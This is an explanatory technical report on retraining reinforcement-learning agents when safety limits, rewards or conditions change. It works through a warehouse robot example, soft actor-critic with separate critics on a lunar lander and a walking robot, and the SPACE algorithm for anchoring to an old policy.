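# Retraining reinforcement-learning agents on new constraints: reusing old skills while learning new ones

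## Why an agent's old behaviour gets in the way of retraining

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

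An agent usually stays in use after its training ends, and conditions can then change. For example, a warehouse may add a safety rule, a robot's joint may seize up, or a customer may want a different task. Engineers can train a new agent from scratch, starting with random network weights, but for large systems this takes weeks if not months of computation, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They can instead continue training the old agent under the new conditions, which is called retraining or fine-tuning.

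Retraining can save a lot of work, but it also fails in ways that training from scratch does not, because a trained agent collects its new training data by repeating its old behaviour. Ide, Mićović and colleagues (2022) retrained a simulated lunar lander to avoid a bomb. In *Soft Actor-Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Faster Retraining*, they describe an intrinsic conflict between exploiting old skills and exploring new ones.

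### How an agent learns

For example, a warehouse robot might carry crates from a loading bay to a shelf. At a junction it can turn into an aisle where people work or go round the outside. The aisle is quicker and gives a reward of 10 per trip, while the outside route gives 7.

The robot's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. An untrained policy might pick each route half the time. In most systems in this report, one neural network, the actor, computes these probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the previous state with the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the new state. Suppose the critic's estimate at the junction is 8.5, the average of the two routes, and the robot turns into the aisle and collects 10. The error is +1.5, so the algorithm raises the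 estimate and makes the aisle a little more likely next time. After enough trips, the robot nearly always takes the aisle.

Some algorithms use each step of experience once and discard it. Others keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Reusing steps gets more learning from experience that is hard to collect, but when the rules change, the buffer still holds rewards from the old ones.

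Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. It is the sum of each action's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A 50/50 choice between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99/1 choice has only 0.08 bits. Training tends to lower entropy, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives why. Reinforcing an action that is already likely makes the policy less random, and in a fairly competent policy the actions that earn reward are mostly the likely ones. In the paper's experiments, GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, removed nearly 90% of the entropy.

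KL divergence measures how far one policy's probabilities are from another's. If a new policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 50/50 and the old policy used 99/1, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 2.3 bits. The order matters, because the divergence of the old policy from the new is only 0.9 bits. Many retraining methods penalise divergence from the old policy, and such a penalty is one form of anchor. Distillation also uses an old policy, but it trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn a skill this way even if its design is quite different from the teacher's.

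### Reward, cost and limit

On half of its trips through the aisle, the robot passes someone too closely. The engineers could subtract something from the reward for each near miss, but then they would have to decide how much crate-carrying a near miss is worth. The usual alternative keeps the two apart. Each near miss adds 1 to a separate total, the cost, and the engineers set an upper limit h on its expected value. Writing J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is:

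maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the problem as finding the best policy among the feasible ones, which are those that satisfy the limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition. Both discount later rewards and costs, which makes no difference to a single short trip.

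With h = 0.25, always taking the aisle has a cost of 0.5 per trip, which is over the limit. Always going round has no cost and earns 7. The best policy tosses a coin to choose between the two routes. On average, this has a cost of exactly 0.25 and earns 8.5. More generally, *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that the best policy under a cost limit may have to be randomised. A retrained agent that still varies its choices may therefore have finished learning.

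The limit also applies only to the average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its limit on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. The coin-tossing robot meets its limit this way, yet has a near miss on half of its aisle trips.

### What changes and what can carry over

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in research benchmarks, the reward and the dynamics (how actions lead to new states) often change from task to task, while the sets of states and actions stay fixed. In the warehouse, a new reward might favour urgent crates. A new cost function might count passing a forklift as a near miss, and a new limit might halve the number of near misses allowed. Wet floors change the dynamics. The robot might also get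 a different task, such as unloading trucks.

Engineers can reuse the network's weights, the policy (as a teacher or an anchor), the critic or the stored data. Which of these are still sound depends on what changed. If only the reward has changed, the old records of where the robot went are still accurate, and the engineers can recompute the rewards attached to them. If the warehouse floor has become slippery, the records are out of date because the same actions now move the robot differently.

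In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested how well a learned policy handled a change before and after retraining. They took a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk to a goal, then disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals. Without retraining, the policy succeeded in 6% of trials with the disabled leg and in none after either of the other changes. For retraining, the researchers reused the policy's weights and updated them after every step, with no replay buffer. The best variant for each change peaked at 97% success with the disabled leg, 85% with moved goals and 68% on the slippery floor. Averages over the whole retraining period were lower, at 75%, 44% and 28% respectively.

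Good starting weights did not guarantee that retraining would work. A variant built on Adam, the most common optimiser, never got past 19%, although it started from the same weights that led to 97% with the broken leg. The study did not train a robot from scratch on the changed conditions, so it shows that retraining can work but not how much the old training helped.

Some systems avoid retraining by taking the cost limit as an input. The planner in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts to limits that change after deployment, and it met them on 36 of 38 tasks. Most agents have no such input, and how much their old behaviour interferes with retraining depends on whether the limit rises or falls.

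### Tighter limits and looser ones

Suppose the robot learned under a limit of 0.6 near misses per trip. It always takes the aisle, which earns 10 and averages 0.5 near misses. If the engineers tighten the limit to 0.55, the robot's policy doesn't need to change. Tightening only removes policies from the feasible set, so if the old best policy is still in the set, it is still the best. If they tighten the limit to 0.25, the old policy is no longer feasible and has to change. This is evident from the robot's own experience, since half of its trips produce a near miss.

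When a limit is loosened rather than tightened, the agent has less evidence that anything has changed. Suppose instead that the robot learned under h = 0.005, or one near miss per 200 trips. The best policy then takes the aisle once in 100 trips and earns 7.03 on average. If the engineers raise the limit to 0.5, a policy that always takes the aisle becomes legal and would earn 10. But the old policy is still legal, so the robot can keep earning 7.03 without a violation, and almost nothing in its daily experience indicates that it could earn about 3 points more.

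In the warehouse, the best achievable reward is 7 + 6h until h reaches 0.5, and after that it stays at 10. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the curve of best achievable reward against a limit is always concave, so each further loosening of the limit by the same amount gains at most as much as the one before. The gain may be zero, so an engineer can't easily tell from the old policy's results whether retraining is worthwhile.

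Many constrained algorithms do respond to a slack limit. They put a price λ on each unit of cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and train the agent on reward minus λ times cost. After each episode with cost C they update the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − h))

where α is a step size. Under the old limit of 0.005, the price settles at 6. At that price the aisle is worth 10 − 6 × 0.5 = 7, the same as the outside route. Once the limit rises to 0.5, the price falls. With α = 0.1 it reaches zero after about 120 trips, but if the policy has not moved in the meantime, the robot has been down the aisle about once. The price is right and the critic is wrong: its estimate for the aisle is still close to 7, when the true figure is 10.

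*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes the same weakness in a baseline whose critic learns from penalised rewards. When the multiplier changes a lot, the whole value function has to adapt, which is slow. The paper also describes a problem that the two-route robot is too simple to show. Some states may be entirely unexplored because they were "hidden behind the constraints", in which case the network also lacks useful internal features for them.

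Girstl and colleagues tested this by training agents on a small two-dimensional map with a diamond-shaped cost pattern. They then inverted the pattern, which put a cost on nearly all the previously permitted ground and removed it from the ground that had carried one. Agents whose feature network had trained beforehand on random observations of the map tended to benefit from full retraining. Without those observations, full retraining sometimes made performance worse. The researchers suspect that missing features were the cause. This seems plausible, but they judged the agents mainly by plots of their paths, and both versions found a way to the goal.

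### How slowly a rare action catches on

The loosened limit leaves the robot with a better action that it almost never takes. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability of taking the aisle, and let a single adjustable number θ determine it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is what the standard softmax output amounts to when there are two actions. With the price of near misses now at zero, the expected reward is

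J = 10p + 7(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to θ, the policy gradient, is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × (10 − 7)

This is a special case of a formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), in which each action's gradient is proportional to its probability times its advantage over the policy's average.

At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so θ starts to move 25 times more slowly for the same difference in reward. The probability itself fares worse. A small change in θ moves p by only p(1 − p) times as much, so p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², roughly 640 times slower at 0.01 than at 0.5. Adding up the time along the way gives the last column of this table:

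| Starting p | p(1 − p) | Attempts per try of the aisle | Time to reach p = 0.5 (from 0.1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 76 |

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, attribute the extra factor p to the agent generating its own data. In supervised learning, where every example comes with the correct answer, the corresponding factor is 1 − p, so learning is fastest when the network is most wrong. This is a large part of distillation's appeal. A teacher that takes the aisle could shift the robot's policy at once, but the robot's own old policy, used as a teacher, would teach it to go round.

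With more than two actions, the best one can at first become less likely. Suppose a third route, through the packing hall, earns 9, and the robot chooses the aisle with probability 0.01, the packing hall with 0.8 and the outside route with 0.19. The gradient raises the score for the packing hall about twenty times as much as the score for the aisle, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the aisle's probability at first falls. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this pull towards a good but suboptimal action a "gravity well". A theoretical guarantee in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) is also weaker when the best action is rare. It guarantees that after t steps the reward is at most 5/(t·c²) below the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so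 far, though actual training may go faster.

The problem is worse when a new behaviour requires several unfamiliar choices in a row. If it takes five, each with probability 0.1, the agent finds it about once in 100,000 attempts. If each probability is halved, the agent finds it about once in 3.2 million. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports a similar effect in research agents that make 75 or more tool calls per task, where a modest drop in the entropy of single actions can lead to a much larger drop in the variety of whole searches.

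These figures assume the plainest form of policy gradient, with no noise, so they don't predict the training time of a real system. Practical algorithms rescale their steps, reward entropy directly or learn from stored data, and each of these can weaken the effect. Still, the effect seems to occur in practice. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, warn that a policy that starts from a low-entropy one "may never explore". Petrenko and colleagues trained a language model on either competition mathematics or a benchmark of everyday app tasks, then switched it to the other. In both directions, models trained with GRPO, which had lost most of their entropy, learned the new task markedly worse than models trained with methods that preserved it. The gap is probably due both to the low entropy these models started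 the second stage with and to GRPO itself, which would have kept reducing entropy during that stage.

### Two tensions that are easy to confuse

So far the difficulty has been about behaviour, namely whether the agent should explore uncertain actions or exploit the ones that have produced the most reward. Retraining also involves a trade-off in the agent's weights, which researchers call stability against plasticity. Pan and colleagues define stability as maintaining performance on earlier tasks while learning new ones, and plasticity as the ability to learn new tasks after the earlier ones.

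If the engineers retrain the robot for a month on delivery trips too short to require recharging, it may lose the ability to dock with its charger, even if it tries every route in the building. This can happen because learning the routes changes weights that docking depends on, so more exploration of routes would not help. Schaul and colleagues show that even one shared weight can cause this interference. In a toy learner with two situations and one shared weight, the gradients for the two situations point partly in opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.5), so a step that improves one tends to set back the other.

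Forgetting and the benefit to new learning are also measured differently. Pan and colleagues measure forgetting by subtracting an agent's score on a task at the end of the training sequence from its score just after training on that task. To measure the benefit to new learning, they compare the area under the agent's learning curve with that of an agent trained only on the new task. If the retrained agent's area is smaller, its old training has hindered the new learning, which is called negative transfer.

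Easing one tension can worsen the other. An anchor to the old policy protects docking, but it also penalizes the robot by 2.3 bits for moving from a 99/1 to an even choice of routes. High entropy helps the robot find the aisle but does not protect docking. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that perfect stability alone is easy to achieve by stopping training, and that storing all past experience or keeping a separate model for every task only moves the difficulty into memory and computation.

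The current policy determines which states and outcomes the agent encounters, so poor exploration limits the data available for later learning. This makes poor exploration hard to distinguish in practice from a network's failure to learn. A flat learning curve may mean either that the agent never tried the right action or that it did and the network could not learn from the result. Training a newly initialised network on the same data would help distinguish these cases.

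Retraining goes wrong in four main ways in the experiments ahead, sometimes in several at once:

- Too little exploration: the old policy gives a newly useful action so low a probability that the agent hardly ever gathers evidence for it.
- Misleading old value estimates: the critic still rates actions by rewards, penalties or dynamics that no longer apply, and so steers the actor wrongly.
- Forgetting: training on the new conditions changes the weights behind a skill that the agent still needs.
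- A network that no longer learns well: after long training, the network learns less from the same data than a freshly initialised one would.

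## A lunar lander that must learn to avoid a bomb

Ide and colleagues started from a standard benchmark in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. The agent controls how hard the engines fire. It earns 100 to 140 points for coming down to the landing pad, 10 for each leg that touches the ground and 100 for a safe landing. It loses 100 points for a crash and 0.3 for each frame in which it fires the engine. An agent trained from scratch averaged 200 points after about 250,000 steps, where a step is one action and its result. By then it landed safely in most episodes.

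The researchers then added a bomb that appears above the landing pad in half of the episodes, once the lander has descended about a quarter of the way. If the lander hits it, the agent loses 150 points and the episode ends. The researchers also subtracted 0.1 points per frame, which penalized slow landings. The agent receives the bomb's coordinates only once the bomb appears, so it can't tell beforehand whether an episode will have one.

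Flying straight to the pad now often takes the lander into the bomb, but it is still right in the other half of the episodes, and once the lander has got round the bomb. As with a tightened limit in the warehouse, the agent has plenty of evidence of the change because it keeps hitting bombs. The hard part is learning to fly around the bomb without forgetting how to land.

### One temperature for two situations

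All of the agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for being random as well as for earning points. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, write its objective as

maximise Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

where r is the reward at step t and H is the entropy of the policy π in state sₜ. The temperature α sets how many points a unit of entropy is worth, and at α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. SAC learns from a replay buffer, and Haarnoja and colleagues used the algorithm to train a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours.

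The critic in SAC estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. The actor then moves towards a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α). If there are only two actions and their values differ by Δ, the better one has probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/α))

Suppose that firing an engine is worth 2 points more than not firing it. The policy makes the right choice 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. If a landing takes ten such choices, the chance of getting them all right falls from 83% to 4%. The real lander picks from a continuous range of engine settings, but temperature affects its choices by the same rule.

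Raising the temperature can help the lander try new manoeuvres near the bomb. But with only one temperature, this also makes the policy more random in states where the old landing skill is enough.

SAC usually adjusts its temperature, α, automatically. Haarnoja and colleagues choose a target for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the average is below the target and lowers it when the average is above. The penalty on near misses in the warehouse is adjusted in the same way, but to keep near misses below a limit rather than to keep randomness above one. The target applies only to the average, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in one state and random in another. For example, if the right action were worth 8 points more instead of 2, the policy would choose it 98% of the time even at a temperature of 2.

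Automatic tuning therefore makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. Suppose the lander spends half its time in landing states, where the value gap is 2, and half near the bomb, and the temperature has settled at 0.5. Because the bomb penalty is large, the critic may soon rate one action near the bomb far above the other, and the policy then stops varying its choice there. This halves the average entropy. To restore it, the algorithm raises the temperature to about 0.65, and nearly all of the extra randomness goes into the landing states. The landing task hasn't changed, but the chance of the right choice there drops from 98% to 96%, and the chance of ten right choices in a row drops from 83% to 64%.

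### Separate critics for landing and for the bomb

Ide and colleagues call their remedy SAC-I, short for SAC with inhibitory networks. It keeps a single actor but gives it two critics, one for the old situation and one for the new. Retraining works as follows:

1. Copy the actor and the critic from the agent that can already land. Add a second critic with random weights for the bomb.
2. At each step, use a rule to classify the current state as "regular" or "inhibitory". In one version, a state is inhibitory if the lander is above the bomb and less than 0.3 from its centre, on a screen 2 units wide.
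3. Store the step in one of two replay buffers, according to its class. Regular steps carry the landing reward, and inhibitory steps carry a separate reward for staying away from the bomb.
4. Train each critic only on steps from its own buffer.
5. Adjust two temperatures, each according to how random the actor is in its own class of states.
6. Update the actor, using the landing critic and its temperature in regular states and the bomb critic and its temperature in inhibitory ones.

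If R stands for regular and I for inhibitory, the last step minimises

J = Σ_k E[ α_k log π(a|s) − Q_k(s, a) ], for k = R and I

where the average for each k covers only the states in that class. This is the usual SAC formula applied twice.

The landing critic keeps learning from regular states and training the actor on them, so the agent practises landing throughout retraining. SAC uses critics only during training, and afterwards the actor flies the craft alone. The rule therefore affects what the actor learns and does not switch between two policies in flight. The researchers considered switching between two policies but rejected the idea because it would take more resources to train.

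SAC-I's separate temperatures stop the algorithm from making up for too little randomness in one class of states by adding it in the other. SAC-I tunes both temperatures to the same minimum entropy, so it doesn't require the lander to act more randomly near the bomb than elsewhere.

In another version, a second agent, which the researchers call the inhibitory policy network, learns the rule. It chooses which critic to apply and receives the environment's reward for choosing well. It has its own critics but shares the two replay buffers.

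The idea came from research on how people stop themselves from acting. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard experiment, the stop-signal task. Participants press a left or right key to match an arrow. On a minority of trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow, and they have to hold back the key press. The usual explanation is that a "go" process races a "stop" process, and the person presses the key if "go" finishes first. In the lander task, landing corresponds to "go" and the bomb to the stop signal.

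The race model assumes that the two processes don't affect each other, which now looks doubtful. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021) reports that they interact when the stop signal comes soon after the arrow, across many versions of the task. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* finds that stopping depends on how easy the "go" stimulus is to perceive. This matters little for SAC-I, which assigns each state to one critic by a rule rather than a race. The comparison with the brain explains where the design came from but isn't evidence that it works.

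### How quickly the lander learned

Ide and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times with different random seeds. The table shows roughly how long each took when a bomb appeared in half of the episodes. The last column adds the 250,000 steps used to train the original landing agent.

| Agent | Steps with the bomb | Including earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC from scratch | more than 1,250,000 | more than 1,250,000 |
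| SAC, retrained | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| SAC-I, retrained | 300,000 | 550,000 |

Even without SAC-I, reusing the old agent saved more than half of the new training, and it still saved steps when the old agent's earlier training is counted. The figures for the two retrained agents are less exact than they look because they use different measures of success. SAC-I averaged 200 points at 300,000 steps, while plain retraining mostly completed the task at 500,000.

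The researchers also removed parts of SAC-I to see which ones mattered. A version with two critics but a single buffer and a single temperature learned more slowly than the full method, and so did a version with separate buffers but one temperature. The first version had two critics, like the full method, so the separate buffers and temperatures seem to have helped beyond any gain from SAC-I having more networks than plain SAC.

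A test of reward shaping complicates the comparison with plain SAC. Shaping means adding rewards or penalties to guide learning towards the goal. The agents in the table paid a penalty at every step near the bomb, which at distance d from its centre was

10,000 × (d − 0.3)⁴

This distance penalty is about 1 point per step at a distance of 0.2 and 16 at 0.1. It presumably applied only within 0.3 of the bomb, since the formula grows again further out. When the researchers removed it and left only the 150-point penalty for a hit, plain SAC learned better, although they had expected the distance penalty to help by giving the lander a signal before a collision. SAC-I learned at a similar speed either way.

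They suggest that SAC-I was unaffected because it estimates the values of landing and avoidance separately. They don't explain why shaping hurt plain SAC, but the size of the penalty may be partly responsible. A lander that spends 30 steps at a distance of 0.15 from the bomb loses about 150 points, as many as for hitting it. A single critic has to add such losses to the value of approaching the pad, which is near the bomb.

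So the table overstates the advantage of SAC-I, because shaping handicapped the plain agent. Without shaping, SAC-I was still ahead, but Ide and colleagues give no step count for plain SAC in that test. In another experiment, a gentler penalty that also discouraged high speed and steep angles helped SAC-I but not plain SAC. Separate critics may therefore make it safer for engineers to experiment with extra rewards.

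### More bombs, and a more cautious lander

If avoiding the bomb interferes with landing, more bombs should mean more interference. The researchers varied the share of episodes with a bomb, and SAC-I took about 200,000 steps to average 200 points when the share was 25%, 300,000 at 50% and 600,000 at 75%. With plain retraining, the average reward dropped sharply around step 50,000 at 75%, even though the agent could land from the start, and there was a smaller drop at 50%. The researchers think that learning to avoid the bomb was interfering with the ability to land, which would make this a case of forgetting. Misleading value estimates may also be partly responsible, since the single critic was revising its estimates for the whole approach at the same time. Average rewards aren't enough to separate the two causes.

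Plain SAC largely caught up with SAC-I in the end at every frequency, although a gap remained at 50%. On this task, SAC-I therefore mainly helps the agent learn faster, with fewer failed landings along the way.

The two agents also flew differently when bombs were frequent. Plain SAC slowed the lander from the start of every episode, while SAC-I kept the old fast descent and reacted when a bomb appeared. People in stop-signal experiments behave much like the plain agent when stop signals are frequent, delaying their responses in case one appears. For this reason, Verbruggen and colleagues recommend using stop signals on only 25% of trials.

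Whether the agent should keep its old descent depends on the task. Slowing down in advance is a sensible response to a likely hazard, as when a driver brakes before a blind corner. SAC-I probably didn't learn to do this because its landing critic is trained on landing rewards and not directly on the bomb penalty. This protects the old skill but may also keep the agent from changing it where that would help. If a new safety rule requires caution before any danger is visible, an agent with a separate critic for the danger could react too late.

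The average reward is also a poor measure of how often the lander still hit the bomb, and Ide and colleagues don't report a collision rate. Suppose a clean landing earns 240 points and a hit ends the episode at −80. An average of 200 would then allow a hit in one episode out of eight, or a quarter of the episodes with a bomb. That rate could be acceptable in a game but not in a warehouse. The bomb penalty is part of the reward and has no limit of its own, so the algorithm can accept more hits in exchange for faster landings.

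Writing the rule that assigns states to critics by hand requires knowing in advance where the new constraint applies. The learned rule removes this requirement, and in the lander task it did as well as a simple hand-written rule that switched critics whenever a bomb appeared. But this was an easy case, because the agent's input clearly marks the change: it includes four numbers for the bomb's position, which hold dummy values until the bomb appears. A slippery floor or a worn joint would come with no such marker.

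### Walking over obstacles

In the second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to walk on flat ground had to cross a course with holes and large blocks. It detects obstacles only through ten distance readings. It gets more than 300 points for reaching the end and loses 100 for a fall.

Under these rewards, plain SAC didn't learn the obstacle course even when it started from the walking agent. The robot often stopped in front of a block and stayed there. This resembles the problem of the loosened limit. Standing still avoids the fall penalty, but a robot that never tries to climb never collects the points beyond the block. Ide and colleagues solved this by removing the fall penalty and adding a penalty for being stuck, which was the sum of the last six rewards whenever that sum was negative. Plain SAC needed both changes to make progress.

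For SAC-I, they trained the second critic on the new reward, this time starting from the old critic's weights. In an adaptive version, the inhibitory policy network also learned how heavily to weight the stuck penalty. This version did best on the obstacle course.

The methods differed most when the researchers mixed flat episodes with episodes full of obstacles. With obstacles in 90% or 70% of the episodes, only the SAC-I agents learned to cross them, although plain SAC used the same altered reward. More flat episodes made the task harder, probably because they left fewer obstacle episodes to learn from. The adaptive version of SAC-I also had steadier rewards, with an average standard deviation of 27.5 in the 90% mix, against 47.5 for the standard version, and 31.7 against 56.3 in the 70% mix.

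As a control, the researchers also trained both methods from scratch on the 90% mix. SAC-I still learned to cross obstacles and plain SAC still learned only the flat terrain, so the separate critics made the mixed task learnable with or without an earlier agent. The old weights saved training time, because the retrained SAC-I agent could walk on flat ground from the start, while the one trained from scratch needed about a million steps to learn this.

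This is the strongest result for SAC-I, but the researchers had to remove the fall penalty from the reward before any of the agents could learn. If falls could damage a real robot, that penalty would be the most important constraint. Both experiments compared SAC-I only with plain SAC, not with other ways of protecting old skills, such as distillation or an anchor to the old policy.

### Later evidence on reusing critics

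Later studies have tested ideas close to those in SAC-I, but on other tasks. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues measured which parts of a trained SAC agent are worth keeping. They took ten tasks for a simulated robot arm and trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs, carrying over different parts from the first task to the second. They scored how much this helped the agent learn the second task, where 0 means no gain over training from scratch and 1 would mean complete success from the first step.

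Carrying over only the critic scored 0.20, carrying over only the actor scored 0.06, and using the old policy to collect the first 10,000 steps of data scored 0.09. Together the three scored 0.35, almost exactly their sum. This supports SAC-I's focus on the critic, with two refinements. The critic did better with a new output layer for the new task, doing worse than training from scratch on 5 of the 100 pairs, compared with 19 when it kept the old output layer. So some separation between old and new values seems to help even when the rest of the network is shared. The bomb critic in the lander task started with no old weights, and it might have learned faster with some.

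The critic also has to be free to change. When Wołczyk and colleagues froze all of it except the output layer, the score fell to −1.29, and all 100 pairs did worse than training from scratch. Tying the critic to old tasks in longer sequences didn't help either. With one method, a fairly weak tie lowered the average success rate from 82% to 77%, and stronger ties lowered it further.

*Continual World* (2021), which introduced the benchmark used in these tests, recommends protecting the actor and letting the critic forget, since only the current task needs the critic. It also notes that if an old task comes back, the critic must relearn it from scratch. In the lander and mixed walking tasks, the old situation comes back in a large share of episodes. A separate critic that keeps learning from its own states is a reasonable way to handle this, and it doesn't contradict the finding that a single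 critic should be free to adapt.

Results differ on how much to protect critics. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests protecting only the neurons most involved in old skills, and finds that this works better on the critic than on the actor. The paper's explanation is that even a protected actor still follows the critic, so if the critic adapts entirely to the new task, the actor shifts toward that task too. This explanation also fits the landing critic's effect in SAC-I. The two sets of results may be compatible, since protecting selected neurons leaves more of the critic free to learn than constraining the whole network does.

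Separate temperatures predate SAC-I. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) uses one for each of ten robot-arm tasks and credits the method to work from 2019. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023) gives each task its own temperature and replay buffer, and *T3S* (2026) uses separate temperatures because tasks may be at different stages of learning. All three papers assign temperatures by task, whereas SAC-I assigns them by state within a task. They adopt separate temperatures as a standard setting, so the lander experiment remains the more direct test of what separate temperatures add.

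SAC-I doesn't guarantee that the lander will avoid the bomb, because its bomb critic influences the actor during training but can't block an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that plain SAC doesn't by itself ensure that a drone avoids collisions either, and recommends adding a safety layer that corrects dangerous actions before the drone carries them out.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, built a method in which one critic does have a veto. They rank the goals, for example with avoiding an obstacle above reaching a target. An action a is allowed in state s only if the avoidance critic rates it close enough to the best one available:

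max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε

If the best action has a value of 10 and ε is 1, the agent may choose among actions worth at least 9. The second critic determines which of these it takes.

They tested this on a two-dimensional map with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The agents learned avoidance first and then navigation, the reverse of the lander's order. Their method was the only one that kept collisions at zero while learning to navigate. Two of the alternatives, SAC and another common algorithm, PPO, were penalized for moving away from the old avoidance policy, but both still lost some of their avoidance skill. Some of the alternatives got higher navigation rewards by driving through the obstacle.

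Combining the two old critics wasn't enough. The combined agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes drove into the U and got stuck, because the navigation critic still scored actions as if the agent could drive straight through. Rietz and colleagues fixed this by retraining the navigation critic on stored data, without any new driving. The old critic's predictions were wrong even though its task hadn't changed, because the veto had changed which actions the agent could take next.

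The method requires someone to choose ε, which is hard when a neural network only estimates the values, and the veto is only as reliable as the avoidance critic. It also assumes that the agent learned about the danger first. The lander learned to land before there was a bomb, so an engineer would have to train the avoidance critic separately and then retrain the landing critic under its veto.

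## Old policies that break new safety limits

With a separate cost limit, an agent can't trade safety for reward as the lander could. But the old policy may break a new limit and still contain most of what the agent needs to know. Anchoring the agent to that policy can speed up learning, but it also pulls the agent towards breaking the limit.

Yang and colleagues, who warned that a low-entropy starting policy may never explore, designed the SPACE algorithm (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration) for this situation. SPACE trains a new network instead of copying the old policy's weights. It uses the old policy only as an anchor, so the old policy can have a different design or come from recordings of a person.

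### Three steps in each update

SPACE measures the distance between the new policy π and the old policy π_B by adding up their KL divergence over the states that the new policy visits:

J_D(π) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_B(·|sₜ)) ]

This total has an upper limit h_D, just as the expected cost J_C has an upper limit h_C. At each update, the agent runs its current policy for a while, and the algorithm then changes the policy in three steps:

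1. Improve the reward. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated reward within a small KL distance of the current one.
2. Return towards the old policy. If J_D is now above h_D, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy that is within h_D of the old one.
3. Enforce the cost limit. If the estimated cost is above h_C, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

A projection is a move to the nearest allowed point. The cost projection comes last, so in principle the safety limit overrides the anchor.

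The working version is less strict. It approximates both limits by straight lines, and to save computation it calculates both corrections from the result of step 1 and adds them. The cost correction therefore ignores the correction towards the old policy. If the old policy has a high cost, the combined step can still exceed the limit.

### Why the allowed distance has to grow

Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy takes the aisle on 99% of trips, and the engineers cut the limit to 0.25 near misses per trip. The robot may then take the aisle on at most half of its trips, and a 50/50 policy is 2.3 bits away from the old one. If h_D is only 1 bit, the robot has to keep taking the aisle on at least 72% of its trips, which causes about 0.36 near misses per trip. No policy satisfies both limits, so steps 2 and 3 move the policy in opposite directions at every update.

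SPACE therefore starts with a small h_D and raises it whenever the cost has risen since the last update or the reward has fallen. The new value is

h_D + v(J_C − h_C)²

where v is a constant. With v = 0.01 and a cost limit of 10, a cost of 30 widens the region around the old policy by 4, while a cost of 12 widens it by only 0.04. The anchor loosens quickly when the agent is far over the limit and hardly at all when it is close. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues set v to 10, with cost limits between 0 and 5, and found that the exact value made little difference.

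Because the formula squares the gap, a cost far below the limit also widens the region, which could help after engineers loosen a limit. With v = 0.01 and a limit of 10, the region widens by 1 unit each time the reward drops for an agent with zero cost. But the rule applies only when the reward drops, so the region would not widen for an agent with a perfectly steady reward. Real reward measurements are noisy, and the noise would probably trigger the rule fairly often.

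Yang and colleagues prove that if the increase is large enough, the region around the old policy reaches the edge of the set of legal policies, so at least one policy satisfies both limits. They don't prove that the region will ever contain the best legal policy. It may not, because the update formula gives an increase of zero when the agent's cost is exactly at the limit, even if a much better policy lies just outside the region.

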